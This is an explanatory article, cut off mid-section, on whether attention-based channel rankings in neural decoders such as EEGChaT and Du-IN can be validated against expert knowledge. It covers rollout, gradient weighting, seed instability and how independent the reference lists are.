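# Checking a Neural Model's Attention Against Expert Knowledge

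## What is compared, and what the comparison is meant to prove

EEGChaT is a neural-network module that ranks the signals from electrodes inside a person's brain by how much they help a computer identify the word the person is saying. In *EEGChaT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the ten highest-ranked signals for each of twelve patients with ten "manually selected" ones. The two lists had many signals in common, which the researchers offer as support for the method's interpretability, meaning roughly that people can understand what the model relies on.

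Comparisons like this are common in explainable AI, the field that tries to describe in human terms how a trained model reaches its outputs. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviews 361 conference papers from 2014 to 2020 and lists about sixty that scored explanations against expectations based on domain knowledge. Such a comparison needs a ranking of the model's inputs and a list of the inputs already known to be relevant.

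### The inputs

A neural model turns input numbers into output numbers through a long series of arithmetic operations, whose constants, called parameters, a computer has tuned on examples. For EEGChaT, the input numbers come from stereoelectroencephalography (SEEG), which records brain activity through thin shafts that surgeons implant deep in the brain. Each shaft, or electrode, records 8 to 16 signals, called channels.

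Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Du-IN*, collected the recordings from twelve epilepsy patients, who read each of 61 Chinese words aloud 50 times. Each example given to the model is a three-second recording, laid out as a grid with a row for each channel and a column for each time step. With about 110 channels (the average per patient) and 1,000 readings a second, the grid holds some 330,000 numbers, from which the model predicts one of the 61 words. Clinical needs alone determined where the electrodes went, so many channels have little to do with speaking, which is why there is interest in ranking them.

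Other models divide their signals differently. The decoder in *EEG-PRIME* (2026) takes as inputs eight short stretches of scalp recording (electroencephalography, or EEG) from each trial. *BEAT-Net* (Ma, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cuts electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) into single heartbeats. A model that reads patient records may have one input for each laboratory value. The choice of inputs limits what can be compared with expert knowledge. For example, a ranking of channels can match an anatomist's view of where speech signals arise, but it doesn't show when they arise.

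### Attention weights

Many of these models contain attention, an operation that blends several inputs into one by taking an average in which some count for more than others. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the transformer around it, and EEGChaT is a small transformer. The model first computes a score for each input. In a transformer the score measures how well two lists of numbers match: a "query", which belongs to the place that gathers the information, and a "key", which belongs to the input. The softmax function then turns the scores $s_i$ into weights $w_i$:

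$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The weights are never negative and add up to one. Each input also has a "value", another set of numbers computed from that input. The model multiplies each value by its input's weight and adds up the products.

Suppose three channels have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and each value is a single number (in real models, it is a list of numbers).

| Channel | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
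|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 1 | 0.665 |
| B | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | 4 | 0.980 |
| C | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | 10 | 0.900 |
| Sum | | 11.107 | 1.000 | | 2.545 |

Channel A has by far the largest attention weight, so it would rank first by attention, but it adds the least to the result because its value is small. An attention weight is therefore different from an importance score, which is any number assigned to an input to express how much it matters to the model. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* calls treating attention weights as importance scores a common conflation in clinical AI.

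Researchers are tempted to treat attention weights as importance scores because the model already computes them, on a convenient scale, and because Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention "could yield more interpretable models" as a side benefit. EEGChaT combines the weights from successive layers into one number per channel. Other researchers get their importance scores from gradients, which measure how much the output would shift if an input changed slightly. They then compare the scores with expert knowledge in the same way.

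### Prior knowledge, and why researchers want the check

Prior knowledge here means what a field believed about which inputs were relevant before anyone trained the model. For speech, Zheng and colleagues cite earlier neuroscience that ties vocal production mainly to the ventral sensorimotor cortex, the superior temporal gyrus and the dorsal laryngeal motor cortex. For imagined hand movements, the relevant scalp electrodes are C3, Cz and C4, which sit over the brain's motor areas. In *DBConformer* (2025), these electrodes repeatedly received higher attention weights across four datasets, which the paper presents as a sign of interpretability.

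The knowledge can also concern timing. Certain brain rhythms, called mu and beta, weaken once a movement begins, and researchers can compare a model's weights over time with that dip. Sometimes the knowledge is an ordered list, such as a published ranking of ECG leads (the views of the heart that the electrodes give) by sex and age. In medical imaging it is often an outline that a radiologist has drawn around a lesion. A definite list or outline can serve as a reference set, the inputs against which researchers score the model's choice. A claim such as "the motor areas matter" is less definite, so the researcher has to decide what counts as a match.

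One reason to check a model's attention, even when the model predicts well, is that there is often little data to judge the predictions by. Zheng and colleagues describe labelling medical recordings at scale as "often impractical or costly". Their dataset has about 3,000 labelled samples per patient, and a tenth of these are used for testing. This leaves around 300 test samples, or five per word, all from the same person with the same implant. A model could do well on such a test by exploiting some quirk of the recording.

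*Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, a review of the field, says that physicians may hesitate to act on a prediction if they cannot tell whether it rests on physiology or on artefacts and quirks of the dataset. *Artificial intelligence in electroencephalography analysis for epilepsy diagnosis and management* describes a similar distrust among clinicians who read EEG, and attributes it partly to features that have no direct connection with neurophysiological mechanisms.

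Researchers also can't understand the model just by inspecting its parameters. BEAT-Net is small by current standards but still has 0.7 million of them, all unlabeled. Comparing the model with textbook knowledge is easier because it requires no new patients or retraining.

Many papers do not even measure the overlap. In a survey by Nauta and colleagues, 312 papers introduced an explanation method, and a third of those evaluated it only with anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples that look right. Similarly, *Signal or noise* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers in clinical AI routinely use importance maps but rarely evaluate them beyond small sets of illustrations.

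### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two ways an explanation can be good. Plausibility is how convincing it is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They wrote about language models, but the distinction has since spread to medicine, where *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) still starts from it.

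An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. In an invented example, a hospital records most of its patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, on one old machine that leaves a faint hum in the signal. A model learns to identify the condition by detecting the hum. A separate program, trained to imitate cardiologists' markings, then highlights the part of each beat that would normally contain the P wave, a small bump that disappears in atrial fibrillation. A cardiologist would find the picture convincing, even though the model never used the P wave.

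Suppose a badly shielded cable in a speech decoder leaks the patient's voice into a channel in the visual cortex. The importance scores rank that channel first, and silencing it makes accuracy collapse. This explanation is faithful, but a neurologist would immediately reject it. Nauta and colleagues repeat a well-known example of the same kind, in which a classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A map that highlights the snow describes the classifier correctly but scores badly against an outline of the animal.

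Terms for these properties vary. Nauta and colleagues use "coherence" for agreement with prior knowledge and "correctness" for faithfulness. In *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration use "fidelity" for faithfulness and define plausibility as agreement with a human explanation that serves as ground truth. This definition is a little narrower than being convincing, and closer to what an overlap score measures. Both groups recommend evaluating the two properties independently.

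Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also rule out scoring explanations against human labels, which would include an expert's list of channels. They argue that such labels record what the model *should* have done, whereas a faithful explanation must also cover the model's mistakes.

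A small experiment with clinicians is consistent with this argument but doesn't settle it. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), clinicians compared 50 pairs of explanations and judged, among other things, which of the two was more faithful. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was −0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. One clinician called 45 of the 50 pairs a tie, and another called none a tie. The researchers attribute the disagreement to small differences between the explanations and to personal habits in declaring ties, and they may well be right.

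The confusion matters most when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case. In *From signal to bedside*, Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman (2026) raise the same worry about cardiologists who see a convincing heatmap over the P wave with no assurance that the model used that wave.

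### Four claims that rest on the same overlap

Researchers use agreement with prior knowledge to support at least four claims, and they often pass from one to another within a paragraph.

The most modest claim is that the model's ranking looks sensible to experts. *Demographic-aware temporal graph attention for fair and accurate cardiac abnormality detection* makes only this claim. The model's attention weights correlated with a published ranking of ECG leads (0.71 for women up to 40, 0.68 for women over 65, where 1 would be the identical order), and the paper calls this evidence of "clinical coherence, not formal validation". Establishing this claim requires an expert list that wasn't derived from the model and an estimate of how much agreement to expect by chance.

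A stronger claim is that the ranking is faithful, meaning that it shows what the model uses. Wang and colleagues ask whether the inputs that EEGChaT selects are "really important for the downstream tasks". They answer partly with the accuracy of classifiers that run on the selected channels, and partly with the overlap. They also present their results as empirical support for the statement that "attention is not not explanation", the title of a 2019 paper by Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter. Evidence for this claim has to come from the model itself. Researchers can get it without an expert by removing or altering the inputs the model ranks highly and checking whether its output changes.

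Some researchers conclude that the model uses the same physiology as the expert. In *EEG-PRIME*, attention was strongest from roughly half a second to two seconds after movement onset, when the mu and beta rhythms dip most, and the paper takes this as evidence that the attention mechanism "aligns with known EEG biomarkers". Ma and colleagues likewise write that BEAT-Net learns attention patterns that reflect clinical heuristics. This conclusion needs more than evidence that the model depends on the right electrode or the right second. An electrode over the motor cortex also picks up muscle activity, and a cue on a screen can set off eye movements in the same second as the imagined movement. The evidence would have to separate the signal the expert uses from others recorded at the same place and time, for instance by altering only the mu and beta rhythms in a recording.

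The last claim is that the model will work on new patients. Few papers say this directly, and they tend instead to deny that the model has learned something accidental. In *A Sliced-Wasserstein Framework on Correlation Matrices for EEG Decoding* (2026), importance scores for a task with flickering lights peaked around an electrode over the visual cortex, and the paper infers that the model captures visual processing "rather than session-specific artifacts". *Brain foundation model-guided source-selective domain adaptation for cross-subject EEG decoding* (2025) draws a similar conclusion about "spurious correlations" from maps of a single participant. A model that relied on the accidents of one session would fail in the next, so ruling them out amounts to a prediction about future recordings. The direct evidence for such a prediction is accuracy on people, sessions and hospitals not used in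 training.

A map of attention weights may do little to show that a prediction is wrong. *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2026) describes a model that detects weak pumping by the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. The paper groups the model's attention maps by whether the prediction was right. In patients the model correctly flagged, the weight lay mostly on the QRS complex, the sharp spike on an ECG that marks the contraction of the ventricles. The pattern was similar in false alarms.

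## Turning attention into a ranked list of inputs

A transformer computes far more attention weights than it has inputs. It represents each input as a token, a list of numbers that stands for one word, one patch of an image or, in EEGChaT, one channel. Each layer contains several units called heads, which work in parallel and have their own queries and keys. In each head, every token has a weight for every token in the sequence, including itself. EEGChaT has two layers of two heads. With about 110 channels and eight extra tokens, that makes some 56,000 weights for one three-second recording, although the design fixes some of them at zero. To reduce these weights to a list of ten channels per patient, Wang and colleagues had to decide which layers to use, what to do with the heads, how to average over recordings and training runs, and where to cut the list.

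### Layers and heads

The simplest ranking uses only the last layer. Many transformers make their prediction from a summary token, an extra token with no input of its own. Researchers rank the inputs by how strongly this token "attends" to each one, meaning how much weight it places there. But by the last layer, the other tokens no longer represent single inputs, because earlier layers have mixed each one with information from other tokens. A high weight on channel 1's token may therefore reflect information that came from channel 2.

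Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured how much this matters in a small six-layer language model that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder, ranked the words by how much the probability of the correct answer changed, and compared that ranking with the summary token's attention. Over 2,000 sentences, the rank correlation (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) averaged 0.69 in the first layer, about −0.1 in the third and fourth, and 0.29 in the last. Attention in the last layer, which researchers look at most often, was therefore a poor guide to the important words here, while attention in the first layer was a fairly good one.

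The usual way to combine attention heads is to average them, as Abnar and Zuidema did "for simplicity". An average gives a head that hardly affects the prediction the same weight as one that determines it. Some later methods, such as *GMAR* (2025), use gradients to weight the heads instead.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back through all the layers to the original inputs. Write $A^{(l)}$ for the attention matrix of layer $l$, in which row $i$ holds the weights that token $i$ places on all tokens. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to what the token already contained, so a token keeps some of its own content. To represent this, rollout adds the identity matrix $I$ (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) and halves the sum, so that each row adds up to one again. It then multiplies the matrices, from the last layer $L$ down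 to the first:

$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(A^{(l)} + I\right), \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)}\,\hat{A}^{(L-1)}\cdots\hat{A}^{(1)}$$

The summary token's row of $R$ gives the scores. Some papers leave out the halving, which scales every score equally and so does not affect the ranking.

Take a model with two layers, one summary token and two channels. In the last layer the summary token attends 0.6 to channel 1 and 0.4 to channel 2. In the first layer it attends 0.5 to each, channel 1 attends 0.1 to itself and 0.9 to channel 2, and channel 2 attends only to itself. After the identity step, the summary token's last-layer row is 0.5 for itself, 0.3 for channel 1 and 0.2 for channel 2. Each of these has to be followed down through the first layer:

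| Route through the last layer | Weight | Reaches channel 1's input | Reaches channel 2's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 | 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 |
| Channel 1's token | 0.3 | 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.165 | 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.135 |
| Channel 2's token | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.200 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

The remaining 0.25 goes to the summary token's own starting content. The last layer alone ranks channel 1 first, but rollout ranks channel 2 first because channel 1's token consists largely of channel 2's content by the time the summary token attends to it. Without the identity step, the scores would be 0.06 and 0.94. Giving a token's old and new content equal shares is a convention, and the proportions in a real model can be quite different.

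In the verb experiment, rollout from the last layer had a correlation of 0.71 with the word-replacement scores, compared with 0.29 for that layer's raw attention. The gain was much smaller in a language model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. Abnar and Zuidema compared both rankings with gradients for that model and found correlations of 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention, so neither ranking was very useful.

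One reason for such weak results is that rollout uses only the attention weights and omits the values, the normalisation steps and the small neural networks between attention operations. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, therefore treat it as a description of how attention spreads through a model, not as an explanation of the predictions. They trained transformers of 3 to 20 layers to predict people's age from 72 blood and clinical measurements. As they added layers, the rows of $R$ became almost identical. The largest difference between two rows, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.17 with three layers to about 0.000002 with twenty, while accuracy barely changed. In a deep model of this kind, rollout gives practically the same ranking whichever token one starts from.

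Rollout also gives the same ranking regardless of which answer is being explained, a limitation that *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes for image classifiers. In a speech decoder, an input that counts in favour of a word can therefore get the same score as one that counts against it.

### How EEGChaT uses rollout

EEGChaT sits in front of a separate classifier and processes each recording as follows:

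1. It reduces every channel to 250 readings a second, so that a three-second channel becomes a token of 750 numbers.
2. It adds eight Channel Aggregation Tokens (CATs), which act as summary tokens. It learns their starting values during training, and a mask stops them from exchanging information with one another.
3. It passes all the tokens through two transformer layers.
4. It computes rollout separately for each head: head 1 of the second layer with head 1 of the first, and head 2 with head 2.
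5. From the CATs' rows it keeps only the entries for real channels and rescales each row to add up to one. Eight CATs and two heads give 16 rows, which form the weight matrix $W$.
6. It multiplies $W$ by the original recording. The classifier receives the result, 16 mixed signals that are each a weighted average of the channels.

The last step is unusual because most researchers compute rollout after training, and the model's prediction doesn't depend on it. In EEGChaT the classifier receives only the mixtures, so an entry of $W$ is the actual proportion of a channel in a mixture. Wang and colleagues also rescale every channel in every recording to the same mean and spread, so a channel can't contribute more than its weight just because its voltages are larger.

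This makes the weights in EEGChaT easier to defend than attention weights in general, but a low weight still doesn't mean that a channel is unimportant. EEGChaT computes $W$ afresh for each recording, from all the channels. If $x$ is the recording, the classifier's input is

$$x' = W(x)\,x$$

and a change in one channel affects both factors. Suppose channel 3 has a weight of only 0.01, but a burst of activity in it moves channel 1's weight from 0.7 to 0.2 and channel 2's from 0.2 to 0.7. Channel 3 supplies one percent of the mixture and decides what the rest consists of.

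A high weight can also mislead, because the classifier can combine the mixtures in any way. Suppose one mixture is half channel A and half channel B, and another is half A and half C. If the classifier subtracts the second from the first, A cancels out, even though its average weight is 0.5, twice that of B or C.

To test the design, Wang and colleagues compared three ways of forming $W$. They gave the module all the channels and used EEGConformer as the classifier each time. Mean accuracy over the twelve patients was 32.82% with per-head rollout, 29.66% when they averaged the heads first, and 30.44% when they used the last layer's attention without rollout. They conclude that different heads learn different combinations of channels and that averaging destroys these combinations. They suggest that the last layer did reasonably well because a two-layer model can concentrate most of what it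 learns there.

Another possible explanation is that the drop with averaged heads comes mostly from having fewer mixtures. Averaging presumably leaves one mixture per CAT, so the classifier gets 8 signals instead of 16. Wang and colleagues also tested four CATs with the heads kept apart, which also gives 8 signals, and accuracy was 30.01%, close to the 29.66% with averaged heads.

The order of the two weaker variants is also uncertain. The published means match the results for individual patients only if patient 11's three figures are in the wrong columns. If the columns are correct as printed, averaged heads would have a higher mean accuracy than the last layer (30.37% against 29.59%). Per-head rollout has the highest mean in both cases. But a more accurate variant doesn't necessarily rank the channels more faithfully.

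### Gradient-weighted attention

Chefer, Gur and Wolf objected in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) that rollout often highlights irrelevant tokens and doesn't distinguish contributions for an answer from contributions against it. They proposed weighting the attention by gradients, but their method also needed a separate procedure for passing relevance scores backwards through every layer. They dropped that procedure in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021), and the simpler rule is easy to apply to most transformers.

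Choose an answer, say one of the 61 words, and let $y$ be the model's score for it. For each attention weight, compute the gradient $\partial y/\partial A$, which is how fast the score would rise if that weight increased slightly. Multiply the gradient by the weight, set negative products to zero, and average over the heads:

$$\bar{A} = \text{mean over heads of } \left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial A} \odot A\right)^{+}$$

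Here $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, and the plus sign means keeping only the positive results. The method starts with $R = I$ and replaces $R$ with $R + \bar{A}R$ at each layer, from first to last. The summary token's row again gives the scores.

Plain attention depends only on queries and keys, while the gradient also reflects the values and all later steps in the model. In the earlier example with channels A, B and C, the output is the weighted sum, so the gradient for each weight equals the channel's value. Each channel's score is its weight times its value, which moves A from first to last. If channel C's value were −10, its product would be negative, so its score would be zero.

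The method ranks the inputs separately for each possible answer, which suits a decoder with 61 words. However, it removes negative products before averaging the heads, so an input still gets a positive score if one head uses it in favor of the answer and another uses it equally against the answer. A gradient also describes the effect of small changes, so it may be a poor guide to what would happen if a channel were removed.

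In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested attention-based rankings on hospital records. The rankings were about 15 times faster to compute than integrated gradients, which adds up gradients over many steps between a blank input and the real one. They were also at least as faithful in most of the tests.

### Averaging over recordings

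All these methods give scores for a single recording, but comparing them with an expert's list usually requires one ranking per patient or per model. The standard approach is to average the scores. Wang and colleagues average $W$ over all of a patient's samples and over heads and CATs.

Ranking by mean weight tends to place inputs that matter a little all the time above inputs that matter a great deal occasionally. If a channel has a weight of 0.5 whenever the patient says one word and zero for the other 60, its mean weight is 0.008, below the 0.009 that each of 110 channels would have if the weight were spread evenly. An anatomist might well have listed that channel, but the averaged ranking would place it low. Averaging within each word first, and then looking at the highest-ranked channels for each word, would reveal it.

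### Different training runs

A number called the random seed determines a model's starting parameters and the order of its training examples, so two training runs that differ only in the seed produce models with different parameters. These models often predict equally well, but their attention can differ a great deal.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2020) reported an early medical example of unreliable attention weights in *Limitations of Deep Learning Attention Mechanisms in Clinical Research*. They trained models to recognise diabetes from 127 variables in a Korean health survey of 33,065 people, using four attention designs and training each ten times. All four predicted very well, with areas under the curve of 0.948 to 0.976 (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing). But in the two ordinary designs, attention weights from different runs were almost unrelated, with average correlations of 0.01 and 0.1.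 Fasting blood sugar, which doctors use to diagnose diabetes, did not rank among the top six variables in any of the four designs.

In the other two designs, the model drew its attention weights from a probability distribution, and the runs agreed much better, with average correlations of 0.99 and 0.66. However, these models spread their weights almost evenly over the variables. A ranking can therefore be very stable but of little use for identifying which variables matter.

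Each run used a different random seed and a slightly different selection of people, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the seed. Kim and colleagues also coded missing answers as 99,999 but scaled all other values to between 0 and 1. Because their models multiply each value by its attention weight, this may have badly distorted the weights.

Yadav and Subbian (2025) report a more recent experiment, the largest on the question, in *When Attention Fails*. They trained 1,000 randomly initialised variants of one model to predict from clinical time series whether patients would die and which severity group they belonged to. The model was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a series one step at a time, with attention added. For the same patient, the attention scores differed significantly between variants, and plots of the weights showed no consistent focus on the same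 measurements at the same times. Yadav and Subbian conclude that attention is unreliable for interpreting such models in clinical decisions.

In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019), Madhyastha and Jain trained text classifiers, some of them on hospital notes, with ten seeds each. On average, 40 to 60% of the most important words or other units differed from seed to seed. In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter trained one model with eight seeds and found that attention hardly changed on sentences from film reviews but varied widely on hospital notes from patients without diabetes.

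Unstable attention can still be faithful, though Yadav and Subbian lean towards concluding that it isn't. If two neighbouring channels carry the same signal, the model from one run may use the first and the model from another run the second, and each ranking can be correct for its own model. The instability does undermine any claim about the architecture or the brain that rests on the ranking from one run.

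Wang and colleagues averaged over nine seeds, which is better than picking one. But an average can also conceal the disagreement. In this invented example, channels A and B carry the same signal, five runs use A, four use B, and every run makes some use of C:

| Channel | Weight in five runs | Weight in four runs | Mean weight | Runs that rank it in the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.176 | 5 |
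| B | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.144 | 4 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.120 | 9 |

After averaging over the nine runs, the top two channels are A and B. No single run produced this pair, and it leaves out the only channel that was in the top two in every run.

We can't tell from the published results whether anything like this happened in EEGChaT, because they give only one overlap figure per patient, for the averaged list. The runs do seem to have differed. With all channels available, patient 11's accuracy averaged 26.64% with a standard deviation of 12.27 points across the seeds, so some runs had presumably learned much more than others, yet all nine counted equally in the averaged list. The lists also depend on the classifier. When Wang and colleagues replaced EEGConformer with a stronger one, the number of channels shared with the manual list changed for ten of the twelve patients, so at least those ten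 lists changed.

Reporting the disagreement takes little extra work, because the runs already exist. Researchers can make a separate top-ten list for each run and compare every pair of lists by the Jaccard index, the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both lists. Nine runs give 36 pairs. They should report the spread as well as the mean. In the example above, the mean is 0.63, but every pair scores either 1 or 0.33, which shows that the runs fall into two groups. They can also count how many runs selected each channel, which would have put C at the top. They can then compare each run's list with the expert's and publish all nine results, along with each run's accuracy.

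### Where to cut the list

Wang and colleagues kept ten channels because the manual list had ten. Matching the expert's list length is convenient, but the model's weights may have no clear gap after the tenth channel, and the apparent agreement can depend heavily on how many channels are kept.

In their models of age, Biccari and colleagues compared rollout with gradient-based scores. The two methods shared, on average, between 50 and 78% of their top six measurements, depending on the number of layers, but over all 72 measurements the rank correlation was close to zero. Random variation between runs can't fully explain this disagreement, since the rollout rankings from three seeds correlated at about 0.65 to 0.80 and the gradient rankings agreed even more closely. The two methods seem to capture different things and to agree on only a handful of measurements. Biccari and colleagues warn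 that the result is sensitive to the choice of six, which is easy to check by repeating the comparison with lists of several lengths.

The weights show whether a cutoff in the ranked list is meaningful. In one of Kim and colleagues' diabetes models with evenly spread attention, the top variable, the amount of walking, had a weight of 0.050 and the second had 0.017. The next four had 0.011 or 0.010. A perfectly even spread over the 127 variables would give each about 0.008, so a top-six list from that model would include four variables that are barely distinguishable from the rest of the survey.

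## Where the expert's list comes from, and whether it is independent of the model

Wang and colleagues call the ten channels on each patient's reference list "manually selected" and "hand-crafted", but they don't explain who selected them or on what grounds. The meaning of a high overlap with EEGChaT's ranking depends on this. If a neurologist chose the channels from anatomy, it means that a person and a model reached similar conclusions by different methods, whereas if another neural network chose them from the same recordings, it means only that two networks agree.

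### Kinds of reference set

Most reference sets in medicine and biology come from one of five places:

| Reference set | Example | Level of detail | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomical regions | Ventral sensorimotor cortex for speech | A region, which may hold dozens of channels or none | Which channels in the region carry the signal, and when |
| Diagnostic criteria | A missing P wave in atrial fibrillation | A feature of the signal, or one laboratory value | Signs that predict the condition but don't define it |
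| Annotations of individual cases | The channels where one patient's seizures begin | A pixel, a channel or a moment | Anything outside the annotator's instructions |
| Curated databases | Genes known to be active in one type of cell | A gene, usually the same for every patient | Genes that few people have studied |
| Lists from earlier studies | A ranking of ECG leads by sex and age | Whatever inputs the earlier study used | Inputs that the study didn't record or its method missed |

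A list of regions depends on how the researcher describes the task. Zheng and colleagues, who recorded the data that EEGChaT uses, separate the areas that produce speech from those that process meaning, which include the left inferior frontal gyrus, the left anterior temporal lobe and the middle temporal gyrus on both sides. Reading a word aloud plausibly involves both groups, but Zheng and colleagues treat their task as speech production. A model that relied on the middle temporal gyrus would score badly against their list and better against a list that included both groups.

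Diagnostic criteria are more precise, but researchers often use the same criteria to label the training data. If they label people as diabetic whenever fasting blood sugar exceeds a threshold, a model that ranks fasting blood sugar first has recovered the labelling rule. This confirms that the training worked, but it's hardly evidence that the model has learned anything else about diabetes.

Annotations describe the actual patient, and one recording can have them at several levels. *Omni-iEEG*, an epilepsy research dataset of recordings from inside the brain, has labels for single events, channels and anatomical locations. The event labels sort brief high-frequency oscillations into those that come with an epileptic spike, those that don't, and artefacts. The channel labels mark where seizures start. Agreement at one level doesn't guarantee agreement at another, because a model could pick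 the right channels and still rely on the artefacts in them.

### Matching the level of detail

The model's ranking and the reference set often differ in level of detail, so someone has to convert one into the other. Suppose 30 of a patient's 110 channels lie in speech-related regions. A model whose top ten channels all fall within those regions has a Jaccard index of only 10/30, or 0.33, although none of its choices is anatomically wrong. To get a reference list of ten, someone must drop 20 of the 30 channels, and the region names don't indicate which ones.

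Vocabulary can cause errors too. *Intracranial Electroencephalography*, part of the BIDS standard for organising brain recordings, defines an electrode as a single point of contact with the brain. Zheng and colleagues use the word for a whole shaft, which holds several contacts. An expert who lists "the relevant electrodes" could therefore mean ten contacts or more than a hundred.

Even a single contact can correspond to more than one channel. Zheng and colleagues used bipolar referencing, in which each channel is the difference in voltage between two neighbouring contacts, so a contact in the middle of a shaft contributes to two channels. If an expert marks that contact, the researcher must decide whether to put one or both channels on the list.

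### How far experts agree with one another

A list from one expert includes that person's habits and mistakes. Researchers can find out how much these matter by asking two or more experts to make lists separately, then scoring the lists against each other with the same measure they use for the model. If two neurologists each list ten channels and share seven, their Jaccard index is 7/13, or 0.54. A model that scores 0.54 against one of them agrees with that neurologist as well as a colleague does, and it would be unreasonable to expect a much higher score. If the neurologists share all ten, their index is 1, and a model that scores 0.54 agrees with them much less than they agree with each other.

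However, a model can agree with experts more than they agree with each other if it doesn't repeat their random errors. Suppose ten channels really matter, and each expert finds eight of them and adds two wrong ones at random. Two such experts will share about 6.4 channels on average, for a Jaccard index of about 0.47. A model that finds all ten will share eight with each expert, for an index of 0.67.

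A model can also exceed the level of agreement between experts merely by learning the habits of the one expert who labelled its training data. Researchers can test for this by comparing the model with an expert who had no part in the labelling.

In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders*, clinicians agreed no better than chance about which explanations were more faithful. Comparing finished explanations is probably harder than marking relevant inputs, so we can't use that result to estimate how well neurologists would agree on a list of channels. But it suggests that researchers should measure the agreement rather than assume it. Wang and colleagues used one list per patient, so we can't tell whether their mean Jaccard index of 0.53 is above or below what two experts would reach.

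### How Du-IN's ten channels were chosen

Zheng and colleagues built a speech decoder called Du-IN on their recordings, and they selected its channels in two ways.

One method selected electrodes by anatomy. Keeping only those "implanted in relevant brain regions" reduced the average number of channels per patient from 109.75 to 12.25, about the number on one electrode, and raised accuracy from 30.12% to 55.92%. The irrelevant channels had evidently made it much harder for the network to learn from some 2,400 training examples per patient.

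The other way used the trained network itself. Du-IN's first layer is a linear projection, which turns the readings from $C$ channels into $D$ mixed signals (16 in the published model). Each channel has one weight for each mixed signal. After training the network to recognise the words, Zheng and colleagues scored channel $i$ by the average size of its weights, ignoring their signs:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D} |W_{ij}|$$

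For example, with three mixed signals, a channel with weights of 0.6, −0.9 and 0.3 scores 0.6, and one with weights of 0.1, 0.2 and −0.3 scores 0.2. Zheng and colleagues then divided each patient's scores by the highest one and multiplied them by the decoding accuracy for that patient, to combine all twelve patients in one brain map. These adjustments don't change each patient's channel ranking.

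They tested the network with the top 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 and 60 channels and found that it did best with about ten, 80% of which came from the same electrode. They used the top ten in all later experiments. Without pretraining, the network reached 56.29% on these channels, almost the same as on the anatomically selected electrodes.

As with EEGChaT's weights, a high score doesn't guarantee that a channel matters, because later layers may cancel out its effect. But Zheng and colleagues rescaled all channels to a common range, so differences in voltage shouldn't distort the scores.

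They also chose the top ten from the training data alone, a sensible precaution that keeps the test recordings from influencing the selection and inflating the accuracy. But the list still depends on a neural network and on the word labels, because the network learned its weights by being trained to predict those labels.

Zheng and colleagues published the resulting list with coordinates and region names, and it differs from what one would expect an anatomist to choose. Of the 120 channels, 20 are labelled as white matter, which consists mainly of nerve fibres. They include the highest-scoring channels for patients 2 and 3. An anatomist looking for speech signals would normally prefer the cortex, where the cell bodies are, although a contact in white matter can pick up activity from nearby cortex. About three quarters of the other 100 channels lie in sensorimotor areas or the upper part of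 the temporal lobe, which fits the earlier neuroscience well.

The exception is Patient 10, for whom nine of the ten channels lie outside those areas, in places such as the angular gyrus, the precuneus and white matter. The network's accuracy for this patient was only 27.07%. The surgeons may not have placed an electrode where it would have been useful for decoding speech. Ranking by weight always produces a top ten, whereas an expert could have said that this patient had only one or two relevant channels.

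### Whether EEGChaT's reference list is the same one

Wang and colleagues probably used Du-IN's ten channels as their "manually selected" list. This is an inference, but several details support it.

The most direct clue is in Wang and colleagues' review of earlier work, where they write that Du-IN achieved its best performance "using manually selected channels". Du-IN's best result, 62.70% with pretraining, came from the ten channels with the highest weight scores. If Wang and colleagues are calling those channels manually selected, they may well mean the same channels when they use the phrase in their own experiments.

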